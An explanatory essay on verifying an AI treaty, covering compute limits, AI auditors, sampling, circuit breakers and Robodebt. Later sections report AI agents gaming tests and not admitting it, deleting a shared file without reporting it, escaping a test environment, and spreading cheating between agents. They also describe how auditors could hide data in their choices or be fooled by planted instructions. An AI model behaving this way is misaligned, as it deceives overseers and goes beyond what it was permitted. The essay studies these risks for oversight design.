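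One of their two approaches uses the confidential computing features that some leading chips already have. As a chip runs, it produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the code and data. The operator gives the string to the inspectors and keeps the data. Later the operator submits the data to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. If the operator has changed anything, the data won't match the string. Programs in the neutral data centre then check the data against the treaty's rules and release only the result, much as an information barrier does for a warhead.

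The other approach puts new devices in the network to make the same kind of commitment about all traffic. Harack and colleagues think engineers could develop and install equipment outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside the chips would take years to spread. Baker and colleagues are more doubtful about the security of existing chips. Harack and colleagues also want research on whether confidential computing can withstand highly sophisticated attacks. Running both approaches in parallel would help, because a cheat would have to defeat two independent systems.

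Neither approach depends on an AI inspector. Harack and colleagues leave it to negotiators to decide whether automated checks are enough or people should review every case or only the ambiguous ones. They also discuss AI-enabled devices, but as things a treaty might regulate. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of effort, partly because armed forces will not want rivals examining their weapons.

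### Where people run short

The draft treaty counts operations largely because nobody can confidently predict, before training, what a model will be able to do. That leaves the harder judgement for later, when the technical body would test new models. It could halt a training run that produced worrying abilities or behaviour, and would use the test results to decide whether the thresholds were still low enough. People can run such tests, but a model might hide its abilities or behave well only while being tested. An AI examiner might catch some of this, but would itself need to be trustworthy. For models below the threshold, the treaty relies instead on the limit being low enough that a mistaken test result is unlikely to be disastrous.

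Training data is hard for inspectors to read because there is so much of it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word). A run of 10²³ operations (FLOP) could therefore train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 2 trillion tokens. One person reading 15,000 words an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need roughly 50,000 years to read them all. Inspectors can count the operations without reading the data, but they would have to read it if the treaty banned training on certain subjects, such as how to automate AI research.

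Sampling and simple statistics would help. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether words occur with the expected frequency, tracing random samples to their sources, and measuring how well an existing language model predicts the text. The last test uses a trained model only to take a measurement, and its errors are fairly easy to study. They also suggest having a capable model search the data for anything suspicious. This would be more flexible, but a cheat could try to write data that deceives the model, and inspectors would need grounds to trust a report that it had found nothing.

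Code is shorter and easier to constrain. An operator might submit a "training" program that simply copies a finished model out of the data, where someone has hidden it. Instead of looking for every such trick, inspectors could require all training code to have the same form:

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Here Wᵢ stands for the model's weights after step i, and each g is a gradient, which shows how a small change in the weights would affect the model's errors. The function u turns the gradients into the next adjustment to the weights and has to be short. Inspectors can calculate the gradients with their own code and compare the results. A cheat could still hide something in the part that measures the errors, but the inspectors would know to concentrate there. The drawback is that honest developers may have to rewrite their programs or work more slowly.

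The research restrictions need the most human judgement. The draft would ban or monitor work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable, makes training much cheaper, helps people train models outside monitored facilities, or improves AI chips. It would permit research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis. Each country would set up an agency to explain and enforce the rules. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could receive asylum abroad.

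The number of people to watch is manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Interviewing all 5,000 for four hours twice a year would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 full-time interviewers. If preparation and follow-up made the total work ten times larger, it would take about 200 people. Small groups pursuing a new approach on ordinary computers would be harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues admit that intelligence agencies might miss them, and AI inspectors would probably miss them too, because there might be no records to read.

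Automation could undermine these methods by leaving fewer people who know about a secret project. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would still build the data centres, lead the organisations and supervise the AI. They also suggest that a treaty could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. This safeguard would again depend on trustworthy AI, although anyone who removed the training could report the violation themselves.

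### How AI progress weakens the scheme

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would become less effective as AI improves. In November 2025, they thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that better models or new training methods could weaken it. On past trends, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² after about 4.2 years, since 3^4.2 ≈ 100. Sixteen H100s could do that in roughly a week without anyone's approval.

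Lowering the thresholds would solve this only for a while. To keep the same control over what people could train, the treaty would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

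The treaty's main safeguard against falling computation requirements is its research ban. If the ban slowed the improvement from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.5, the same hundredfold fall in computation would take about 11 years instead of four. However, progress can be sudden. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Someone could make a similar discovery in secret, and the treaty's officials might have no warning.

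Reviews of newly trained models are meant to reveal progress that the ban has failed to stop. The head of the technical body could then tighten the thresholds immediately, but only for 30 days. After that, the United States or China could veto the change. The veto is a sensible check on a powerful official, but it also lets either country block the response if it benefits from the progress.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on computing power or capabilities can last indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before the same abilities spread. Rules on chip production and algorithm research could provide more time, but they would have drawbacks. The draft treaty includes both kinds of rule, so the two proposals differ less on what is technically possible than on how long a halt should last.

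Models that people are still allowed to use may be a bigger problem than new ones, because it is much easier to check that nobody is training a model than to check that an existing model is not doing banned research. Scher and colleagues could largely set aside the problem of checking existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence. Models have become much more capable since then, so a treaty signed now would probably have to require monitoring of what people use them for.

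Some of the draft's simplest tools would then stop working. In 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so inspectors could prevent large-scale training by allowing only slow cables. Slow cables would not stop a finished model from designing a better algorithm. Inspectors would have to examine the model's work, which would be far too much for people to read. Software could search for obvious signs of banned research, but a developer could divide the research into harmless-looking pieces. Recognising the whole project might require an AI system about as capable as the one doing the research, and inspectors would have to be able to trust it.

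Governments could still refuse to use such a system. Under the draft, chips stay off when nobody can verify what they are doing, and people can confirm that a chip is off. Governments would then lose the useful work those chips would have done, from medical research to office tasks, and the loss grows as models become more useful and harder to supervise. Trustworthy AI inspectors would let governments keep more chips running, but without them governments could still enforce a stricter treaty if they were willing to give up the benefits.

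## AI auditors that read a rival's secrets

If a treaty let useful chips keep running, inspectors would need to read a company's code, training data and research notes to know what it was doing with them. Few companies would show these to a rival government's officials, who could not read them all anyway. An AI auditor might solve both problems by reading one party's confidential records and reporting only agreed findings to the other. This approach depends more directly on trustworthy models than any other verification proposal, because the party relying on the findings never sees the evidence behind them.

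In its March 2025 list of useful AI tools, Forethought suggested AI arms inspectors that governments could trust not to leak sensitive information. An operator can wipe an AI inspector's memory after it has seen a secret, which isn't possible with a human inspector. Forethought added that sufficiently robust AI could enforce some treaty provisions, but did not describe how an AI inspector would work.

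### Forethought's auditor

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) describes steps for one organisation to prove something about its work to another without handing over its records.

1. A and B jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it must answer.
2. The auditor reads all of A's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing.
3. It forms hypotheses about each question, searches the data for evidence and works out how strongly the evidence supports each one.
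4. It writes a report that answers the questions. The report also covers how good the auditor's access was and whether anyone seemed to be trying to distort its conclusions.
5. A and B both receive the report, and the operator deletes A's data from the auditor's servers.

A, the party being audited, has to trust the auditor and its operator not to leak anything. B, its rival, has to trust the auditor's answers and believe that A's data were complete and genuine. A more ambitious version would replace trust in the operator with evidence about the hardware, such as proof that it runs the agreed program, keeps no data and sends no hidden signals. Forethought even imagines robots that visit A's offices and interview its employees.

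The data may be the hardest part for B, since a determined government could build a false archive for the auditor to read. Forethought suggests first building a system that tries to detect whether its surroundings are real or counterfeit. But a model that can recognise a staged archive can probably also recognise a staged test of its own honesty.

Forethought thinks the technology is difficult because the most useful versions may need to be very reliable. It tentatively suggests starting with commercial uses. An auditor could confirm that the documents a company withheld from a lawsuit were legally privileged, or show investors that a business was viable without revealing its detailed accounts. Forethought also describes a related tool that checks public institutions' claims against their internal records. It thinks such a tool could already be decently reliable, but would need to be much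 more so if an institution manipulated its records, perhaps using its own AI. An auditor for a treaty between rivals would have to meet that higher standard from the start.

### Trusted models in place of cryptography

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, arrived at a similar design starting from cryptography. Cryptographers know how two parties can compute a joint answer without showing each other their data. In the classic example, two millionaires find out who is richer without revealing how much they have. But the parties must first express their question as a circuit of simple logical operations, and the work required grows with the size of the circuit. Comparing two numbers takes only a small circuit, but nobody knows how to write one for a question like "Does this code amount to banned research?"

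The researchers, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, propose putting such questions to a language model in a tightly restricted computing environment. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customer data safely.

1. The regulator and the business agree on a model, the exact wording of its instructions and the only permitted answers, YES and NO.
2. They fix these choices in the system.
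3. The model examines the company's code and database but cannot change them.
4. The system allows only a YES or a NO to leave.
5. Both sides receive an alert if the answer is YES, meaning that the model has found unsafe storage.

Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions for trusting such a system. The model must be stateless, retaining nothing between uses. Fixed rules that users can verify must control what information goes in and out. The model must also be trustworthy and capable of the task.

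Engineers can work towards the first two conditions with hardware, much as they did for warhead inspection. They could X-ray a chip and compare it with its blueprints, enclose it in metal to block radio signals, and cut its power to clear the memory. But the third condition requires a model that behaves as all the parties expect. Shumailov and colleagues call this alignment, and their design assumes the model already has it.

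They acknowledge that their guarantees rest on judgements about a model rather than on mathematical proof. This is partly unavoidable because human language is too imprecise to define every correct answer. They also point out a drawback of using an open model, whose weights anyone can download, as the auditor. Both sides can examine the model, but the party facing an audit can also practise on its own copy until it finds records that fool the auditor.

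To see whether models were capable enough, Shumailov and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash check whether the points of a network had been coloured with three colours so that no two connected points matched. Across 1,000 random networks, the model was right only 35% of the time. When it approved a colouring it was usually correct, but it recognised only 14% of the valid ones. The model dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current ones, so its score matters less now than the finding that it did better when it wrote a program to check the colouring. People can inspect and run a program themselves, so for rules that a program can express, they don't need to trust the model that wrote it.

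### A working prototype

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) presents what they describe as the first working version of the idea. They ran three small open models using confidential computing, and the hardware signed certificates that let either party confirm that nobody had swapped the model.

The secure hardware did not stop the models from revealing secrets in their answers. When the researchers asked questions designed to extract protected details, the undefended models revealed them in 49 to 100% of tests. The rate fell to between 0 and 4% after the researchers trained the models to resist such questions and had another model check each answer and rewrite it where necessary. The cryptographic alternative would also hide the data during the computation, but it takes about five minutes or more per output token, so a 500-token report would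 take almost two days.

Even a low leak rate is a problem if the rival can keep asking questions. If each hostile question has an independent 1% chance of extracting a secret, 100 questions have a 63% chance of extracting at least one. Forethought's rule that both sides agree on the questions beforehand would therefore protect A's secrets as well as keep the audit focused.

The prototype has other limits. To conceal which records are relevant to a question, it searches every record each time, which Duddu and He consider impractical for more than 100,000 records. A large AI company would have many more messages and files than that. The prototype's security also depends on chips from Intel and Nvidia, which the Chinese government may not trust. The tests measured accuracy and leaks, but could not show whether a model would deliberately give a false answer to protect someone.

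### Ten violations in 10,000 workloads

How much a false answer matters depends on what people do with it. Suppose a data centre operator declares 10,000 workloads (jobs it says its chips have run), and 10 of them break a treaty. An honest but imperfect auditor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags about 100 others, or 1% of the rest. People then review about 109 cases rather than 10,000.

Only 8% of the flagged workloads are violations. An auditor that could impose penalties would penalize about 11 legitimate workloads for every violation. Human reviewers can clear the legitimate ones, though this takes some time. The honest auditor still misses one violation, but the reviewers have found nine and know that something is wrong.

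Now suppose the auditor is disloyal. It still flags about 100 innocent workloads, so that it seems to be doing its job, but it passes all 10 violations. Reviewers who look only at the flagged cases will find nothing. Their remaining defence is to check some of the workloads that the auditor passed. If they choose a random share *f* of all the workloads, and *k* of the workloads are violations, their chance of finding at least one is about

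1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

With 10 violations, checking 5% of the workloads gives a 40% chance of finding at least one. Checking 20% raises the chance to 89%, and a 95% chance requires checking about 26%, or 2,600 workloads. If the operator commits 10 new violations every quarter, checking 5% each quarter gives an 87% chance of finding at least one within a year. As with the British consultation tools, people should choose the sample only after the auditor has finished.

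Random checks are much weaker against one hidden violation than against many, as with a single faked segment of a training run. Checking 5% of the workloads finds a single violation only 5% of the time, and that violation could be the training run the treaty was meant to prevent. Sampling can therefore make a disloyal auditor tolerable when violations are small and frequent, but when one violation could be catastrophic, people would have to check nearly everything or find another reason to trust the auditor.

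### Filter or judge

In this example the auditor works as a filter. It selects what people should look at first, and they decide whether a violation occurred. Reviewing the flagged cases and a 5% sample takes about 600 reviews instead of 10,000. An auditor becomes a judge when its finding is final, either because it has formal authority or because nobody else is allowed to see the evidence.

Secrecy favours an AI auditor that judges compliance itself over one whose findings people check. Reviewers can check 500 random workloads only if the operator discloses them, and the auditor was supposed to make this disclosure unnecessary. Forethought's tool for overseeing public institutions faces the same conflict. In the simpler version, people review the most important irregularities, so nobody has to assume that the AI is infallible. In the ambitious version, the AI works in a secure environment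 where no person has access to the full data. Both versions save labour, but the ambitious one also keeps the data secret and requires much more trust in the AI.

As a compromise, a treaty could have a small joint team review cases inside a guarded building, perhaps the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. The operator would then reveal some secrets to a few people it had helped to select. Whether it would agree presumably depends on which secrets they were. A company might let reviewers see what a workload is for, but not the algorithm that gives the company a lead over its competitors.

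Even a filter that reports only a list of flagged workloads could leak secrets. A warhead detector with one light reveals a single bit per measurement. But an auditor that flags 100 innocent workloads out of nearly 10,000 can choose them in so many ways that its choice could carry about 800 bits of hidden information, enough for six standard encryption keys. The operator could read the whole list and see nothing wrong. Written reports can leak more, because every choice between two synonyms can hide another bit.

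### How current models behave

How models behave in other work gives some idea of how much trust an AI auditor would deserve. The most relevant evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model cheats to make a task look complete. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents do this. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 computing environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

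Cheating rates vary widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, according to Gray Swan. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures come from a particular set of scenarios, so they don't predict what share of workloads a model would mishandle. But the worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, and a treaty's negotiators could choose from the models that cheated least.

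Their choice may be harder than the ranking suggests. A Chinese inspector would want a model whose weights China could examine, and Shumailov and colleagues note that fully verifying what a secure processor is running generally requires an open model. But open models from Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, while the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. American companies could let Chinese inspectors examine a closed model, but they would give up some of the secrets the treaty was supposed to protect.

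*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports similar cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. This is a problem for the fourth step of Forethought's design, in which the auditor describes the quality of its own work. An auditor that skipped half the files might not mention it in its report.

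Confinement can also fail. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents were trying to get a better score rather than to spy, but an AI auditor that escaped for a similar reason could still leak an operator's secrets.

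Cheating may also spread between agents, and an audit of 10,000 workloads would probably use many agents at once. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject it. The habit carried over to new problems, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

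These agents were trying to pass automated checks on their work. An auditor might face similar temptations if its operator judged it by how many workloads it finished. If one auditor approved a workload without reading it, the others could follow its example. Vaid's results suggest that catching the first auditor would not be enough, because the others might already have seen what it did.

Separating the agents would help stop cheating from spreading between them. Shumailov and colleagues' requirement that a model retain nothing between uses would prevent it from learning bad habits from earlier cases, and the operator could also hide each agent's work from the others. But if a developer has split up a banned research project, an agent that sees only one piece has little chance of recognising it. Agents would have to share their findings to connect the pieces, which could also let them share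 ways to cheat.

### Why copies of one model fail together

Agents that never communicate can still fail together if they run on the same model, for the same reason that agreement between similar policy advisers is weak evidence. Suppose an auditor misses a violation 10% of the time. Three auditors with independent errors will all miss it only 0.1% of the time, but three identical copies will all miss it 10% of the time. If half of each auditor's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, all three will still miss the violation about 5% of the time.

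An operator who wants to cheat can search for such a blind spot. If it finds a way of writing code that one AI auditor always passes, the trick should work on every copy of that model, in every data centre and perhaps under every treaty that uses it. Hidden instructions in the records could also deceive every copy if the model tends to obey text that it reads. Human inspectors make mistakes too, but the same story may not deceive all of them.

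With this problem in mind, Duddu and He chose a model from a different developer, Qwen3-8B, to check the other models' answers for leaks. But they also used Qwen3-8B to judge afterwards whether any paraphrased secrets had got through. The judge could have missed the same paraphrases as the checker, so the true leak rate may be higher than they reported. Their count of word-for-word leaks doesn't have this weakness because it relied on simple text matching.

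Rival governments could instead each supply their own auditor. If people reviewed every workload that either of two auditors flagged, and the auditors' errors were independent, the expected number of missed violations in the earlier example would fall from 1 to 0.1, while false alarms would roughly double to 200. A Chinese auditor could also catch violations that an American auditor might secretly overlook out of loyalty to an American company.

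The American company would then have to let a Chinese model read its secrets and rely on the hardware and the limits on output to prevent leaks. As in warhead inspection, these limits protect the inspected side better than the inspecting side, so the inspecting side has more reason to want its own model. It would not have to authenticate a model that its rival built, but its own model might still be misaligned and serve neither government. Two misaligned models might even protect the same AI projects if both had learned to favour AI development for its own sake.

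### Biological weapons and AI as support

Some specialists in other kinds of arms control think an AI system should never judge compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention dates from the 1970s and has never had an agreed way of checking compliance. The last major attempt to create one failed in 2001. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system should only support the people who assess compliance.

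Under this proposal, AI would read the reports that member states voluntarily submit each year, along with scientific papers, patents, budgets and purchasing notices in many languages. It might flag a sudden change in what a country was buying, or a laboratory that abruptly stopped publishing. A human analyst would review each flag, which would be grounds for asking a question, not a finding of guilt. The state would receive the reasoning behind any concern and have time to reply in writing. Unresolved questions could go to the formal consultations that the convention already provides for.

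One argument for this limit is that states are unlikely to accept a verdict whose reasoning they cannot examine. They would also worry about who ran the system, especially if it belonged to one country or company. Another argument is that the public data are incomplete. Of the 113 states that submitted reports, 74 kept them restricted, so a system using only public information would have reports from only 39. Even a perfectly aligned model would then tend to flag the open states and overlook the secretive ones. Hostile states could also feed the system false information or trick it into misbehaving, and Georgetown Security Studies Review recommends regular attempts to break it and random checks on its work.

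It proposes a one-year voluntary trial that would rely mainly on open sources and involve no laboratory visits. The organisers would publish summaries of the findings but not the code or the models. That choice fits poorly with the complaint about unexplained verdicts, since a sceptical state could read the conclusions but not test the system that produced them. Still, the stakes would be low, because a false alarm would lead to a polite question and people could check most flags against public documents without exposing anyone's secrets.

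An auditor of AI companies would rarely have that advantage, because its evidence would be confidential. A rule that AI must never decide compliance would therefore mean either showing the evidence to people or giving up some kinds of verification. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty does the latter by requiring chips to stay off when nobody can verify their use.

The rule also covers less than it seems to, because people see only the cases the AI flags. In the example of the 10,000 workloads, people decide 109 cases, and the AI clears the other 9,891 without human review unless the operator lets people check some of them too.

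## Enforcement at machine speed: market circuit breakers and Robodebt

Advanced AI may leave little time to stop a violation once inspectors have found it. A program might attack a network or improve its own successor before a committee can meet. This is part of the argument that governing AI requires trustworthy AI. If people are too slow to enforce the rules, machines will have to, and machines with that much power would need to be aligned. Fast enforcement doesn't necessarily require an intelligent machine, though. Stock exchanges and governments have used very simple programs to enforce rules automatically for decades, sometimes with good results and at least once with disastrous ones.

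### Halting the stock market

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 22.6% in a day. The exchanges responded in 1988 with circuit breakers, rules that pause all trading when prices fall too far. According to the *Working Group Staff Report on Circuit Breakers*, their purpose was to provide orderly, planned halts instead of the improvised ones that occur when a market runs out of buyers.

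The current circuit-breaker rule, which dates from 2012, compares the S&P 500, a broader index, with its level at the previous day's close. The New York Stock Exchange describes the rule in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021), published by the SEC, the US market regulator.

- If the index falls 7%, trading stops for 15 minutes.
- If it falls 13%, trading stops for another 15 minutes.
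- If it falls 20%, trading ends for the day.

The first two halts apply only before 3:25 pm, and each can happen only once a day. If the index closed at 3,000, the next day's thresholds would be 2,790, 2,610 and 2,400. Anyone can read the whole rule and calculate these thresholds in advance.

The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as fear of COVID-19 spread. The index crossed the threshold at 9:34:13 am on 9 March, at 9:35:44 am on 12 March, at 9:30:01 am on 16 March and at 12:56:17 pm on 18 March. On 16 March the market had been open for about one second, and most of the companies in the index had not yet had their opening auction. No official could have decided to halt trading in that time. The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds and started to reopen them 15 minutes later.

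Staff at the exchanges and regulators still had plenty to do. On each of the four days, they joined a conference call before the index had fallen 7% and stayed on it until trading resumed. CME, the Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index, stopped its own trading manually when it heard the announcement on the call. This took about a minute, during which roughly 4,400 contracts were traded. That delay was tolerable for futures contracts, but it suggests how slow even a well-prepared person is compared with a program.

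The New York Stock Exchange concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm, but the evidence for this is limited. Prices became less erratic after trading resumed, but they might have done so anyway, and the index fell further after every halt. On 16 March it closed 12% down. Also, the group that studied the halts was made up of the exchanges and other bodies that run the system, along with industry advisers. The evidence is much clearer that the halts began when they should have and ended on time.

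The exchanges needed several attempts to find sensible thresholds. On 27 October 1997 they halted trading after the Dow had fallen only 4.54%, though a fall of that size had happened on 11 earlier days since 1945. Selling continued when the market reopened, perhaps partly because traders expected a second halt to close it for the day, as it did. The exchanges then raised the first threshold to 10%. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% in 13 minutes and recovered within minutes, without triggering a halt. The exchanges eventually settled on 7%. They could learn from these mistakes because the market survived them, but governments that set a threshold for dangerous AI may not get as many attempts.

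A published threshold can also change how people behave. In 2016 an advisory subcommittee warned that Chinese traders had rushed to sell as prices approached a 7% limit, hoping to get out before trading halted. The exchanges found no sign of this in March 2020. An AI developer might similarly hurry to finish a training run before a known limit took effect, or design the run to stay just below it.

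Traders have to trust the index that triggers a circuit breaker, even though the breaker itself has no intentions to trust. The company that calculates the S&P 500 does so separately in three data centres and compares the results, but the New York Stock Exchange acknowledged that there was no completely independent backup. The number that triggers a halt would be harder to trust under an AI treaty, because it might come from the data centre under suspicion.

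### How Robodebt created false debts

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to enforce a bad rule. It tried to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their income. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only a total for the year. The software divided that total evenly among the fortnights, in a process called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the person could not explain a discrepancy, the government treated it as evidence of an overpayment.

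Suppose, with invented figures, that a student works for half the year and earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then studies for 13 fortnights with no income and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 in a fortnight. Her total income is A$26,000, so the software assumes she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. It then calculates what she should have received while studying:

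600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$200 per fortnight

She received A$600, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200. A 10% penalty, which the early system often added automatically, brings the bill to A$5,720. But she reported her income honestly and owes nothing. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that students were particularly exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

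Before Robodebt, officials had caught many such errors. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman (Glenn, 2017), explains that data matching produced roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, of which staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. Staff could contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. For 2016–17 the department planned about 783,000 reviews, almost 40 times the number staff had investigated each year, and left recipients to find the evidence themselves.

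According to the overview by the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the department was sending 20,000 notices a week by late 2016, about as many as its staff had previously reviewed in a year. Some concerned income from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Officials deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters to push people online. Many letters went to old addresses. Trials in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that most debts would rest on averaging. By 27 January 2017, debts rested on averaging for 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online system.

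The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

### Oversight that failed

Robodebt used no AI, and the software mostly did what officials wanted. It had faults, such as counting some earnings twice, but the main problem was the rule it applied. In 2014 government lawyers warned that income averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Bereaved relatives linked several suicides to the debts.

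Several people and institutions could have stopped the scheme earlier. A tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, as Beach notes, but the government kept using it. In 2017 Glenn found the debts accurate on the information the department had when it made each decision, but that information did not include some people's payslips. Officials had given the Ombudsman's office a false explanation of why the 2014 legal advice no longer applied. Human oversight was available, but it depended on officials being willing to tell the truth and obey rulings.

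An AI system perfectly aligned with the department would probably have sent the same letters. A system built to refuse unlawful orders might have objected, but only if it recognised that the order was unlawful, something senior officials avoided admitting for four years.

Remedying the harm took far longer than creating the debts. The government had already refunded A$707.9 million by the time of the first settlement, for A$112 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The Royal Commission then uncovered documents suggesting that some officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about it. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Rowland's *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* called this potentially the largest class action settlement in Australian history.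 The court approved it in June 2026, with up to A$73.5 million more for legal and administrative costs. Payments to people who want an individual assessment are expected to begin in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme started, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This is roughly the sum of the two settlements and all the cancelled debts, including about A$1 billion that nobody had paid. Refunds and settlements alone come to about A$1.4 billion. The welfare package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

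The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that departments publish the rules and algorithms, and that an independent body audit them. The problem has since recurred in the Targeted Compliance Framework, the welfare system that Deloitte reviewed in its report with false references. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (August 2025) called for automated decisions to follow the law and for agencies to keep testing the software.

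### Which step has to be fast

Both the circuit breaker and Robodebt applied a simple rule automatically. But the circuit breaker directly measures what it is meant to respond to, a fall in the S&P 500, whereas Robodebt used averaged income to guess what someone had earned in a fortnight. A trading halt also ends by itself after 15 minutes, while a Robodebt debt stayed in place until the recipient disproved it. The circuit breaker is therefore a better model for enforcing an AI agreement quickly, because it gives people time to decide what to do next without accusing anyone.

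Enforcing an agreement involves detecting a possible breach, making a final judgement and imposing a penalty. A temporary halt can come between detection and judgement, and is often the only step after detection that has to happen quickly.

A training run that lasts a month leaves time for people to do all of this. Under the nuclear test ban's procedure, for example, inspectors would arrive within six days of a request, including the time for a vote. But a very large data centre could exceed a low limit within hours, so an automatic pause would be useful there. False alarms would be affordable if the pause were short. If chip time costs $2 an hour, pausing 100,000 chips for 15 minutes wastes about $50,000, while keeping them off during a 60-day appeal would waste $288 million. Software can therefore trigger a short pause on fairly weak evidence, but people should decide whether to impose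 a long one.

A cyberattack requires faster detection and containment, perhaps within seconds. Software can block an account or disconnect a machine without knowing who is behind the attack. Identifying the culprit and deciding on a punishment can wait, and probably should. Attackers often work through hijacked computers in other countries, so a program that retaliated immediately could easily hit the wrong target.

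A rapidly self-improving AI system is the hardest of these cases. If AI does most of the research on its own successors, its abilities might change greatly between meetings of a treaty's council. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that governments agree beforehand on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown or pause in development before a dangerous ability appears. The suggested signs include a rapid increase in the research AI does on its own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual growth in computer use.

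Some of these signs require more judgement than others. A meter can measure computer use, so a simple program could trigger a pause when use rises too quickly. But someone has to decide whether a model manipulated a test or misunderstood it. Governments could rely on easily measured signs and set the thresholds low, accepting more false alarms, but they would then miss a system that improved through better algorithms rather than more chips.

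A pause also helps only if people can use the time. Fifteen minutes may be enough for traders to reconsider their orders, but researchers might need months to understand a new model. If they still could not tell whether it was safe, governments would have to extend the pause, take the risk or use another AI system to assess it. Governments might therefore need trustworthy AI to decide whether to restart development, even if a simple program had been enough to stop it.

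### Limits built into chips

Governments could make pauses harder to evade by building them into AI chips. For example, each chip could count its operations and stop when it used up its allowance, resuming only after it received a digitally signed permission. Ordinary software can check a signature almost instantly. Without that permission, the chip would stop even if its owner had expelled the inspectors.

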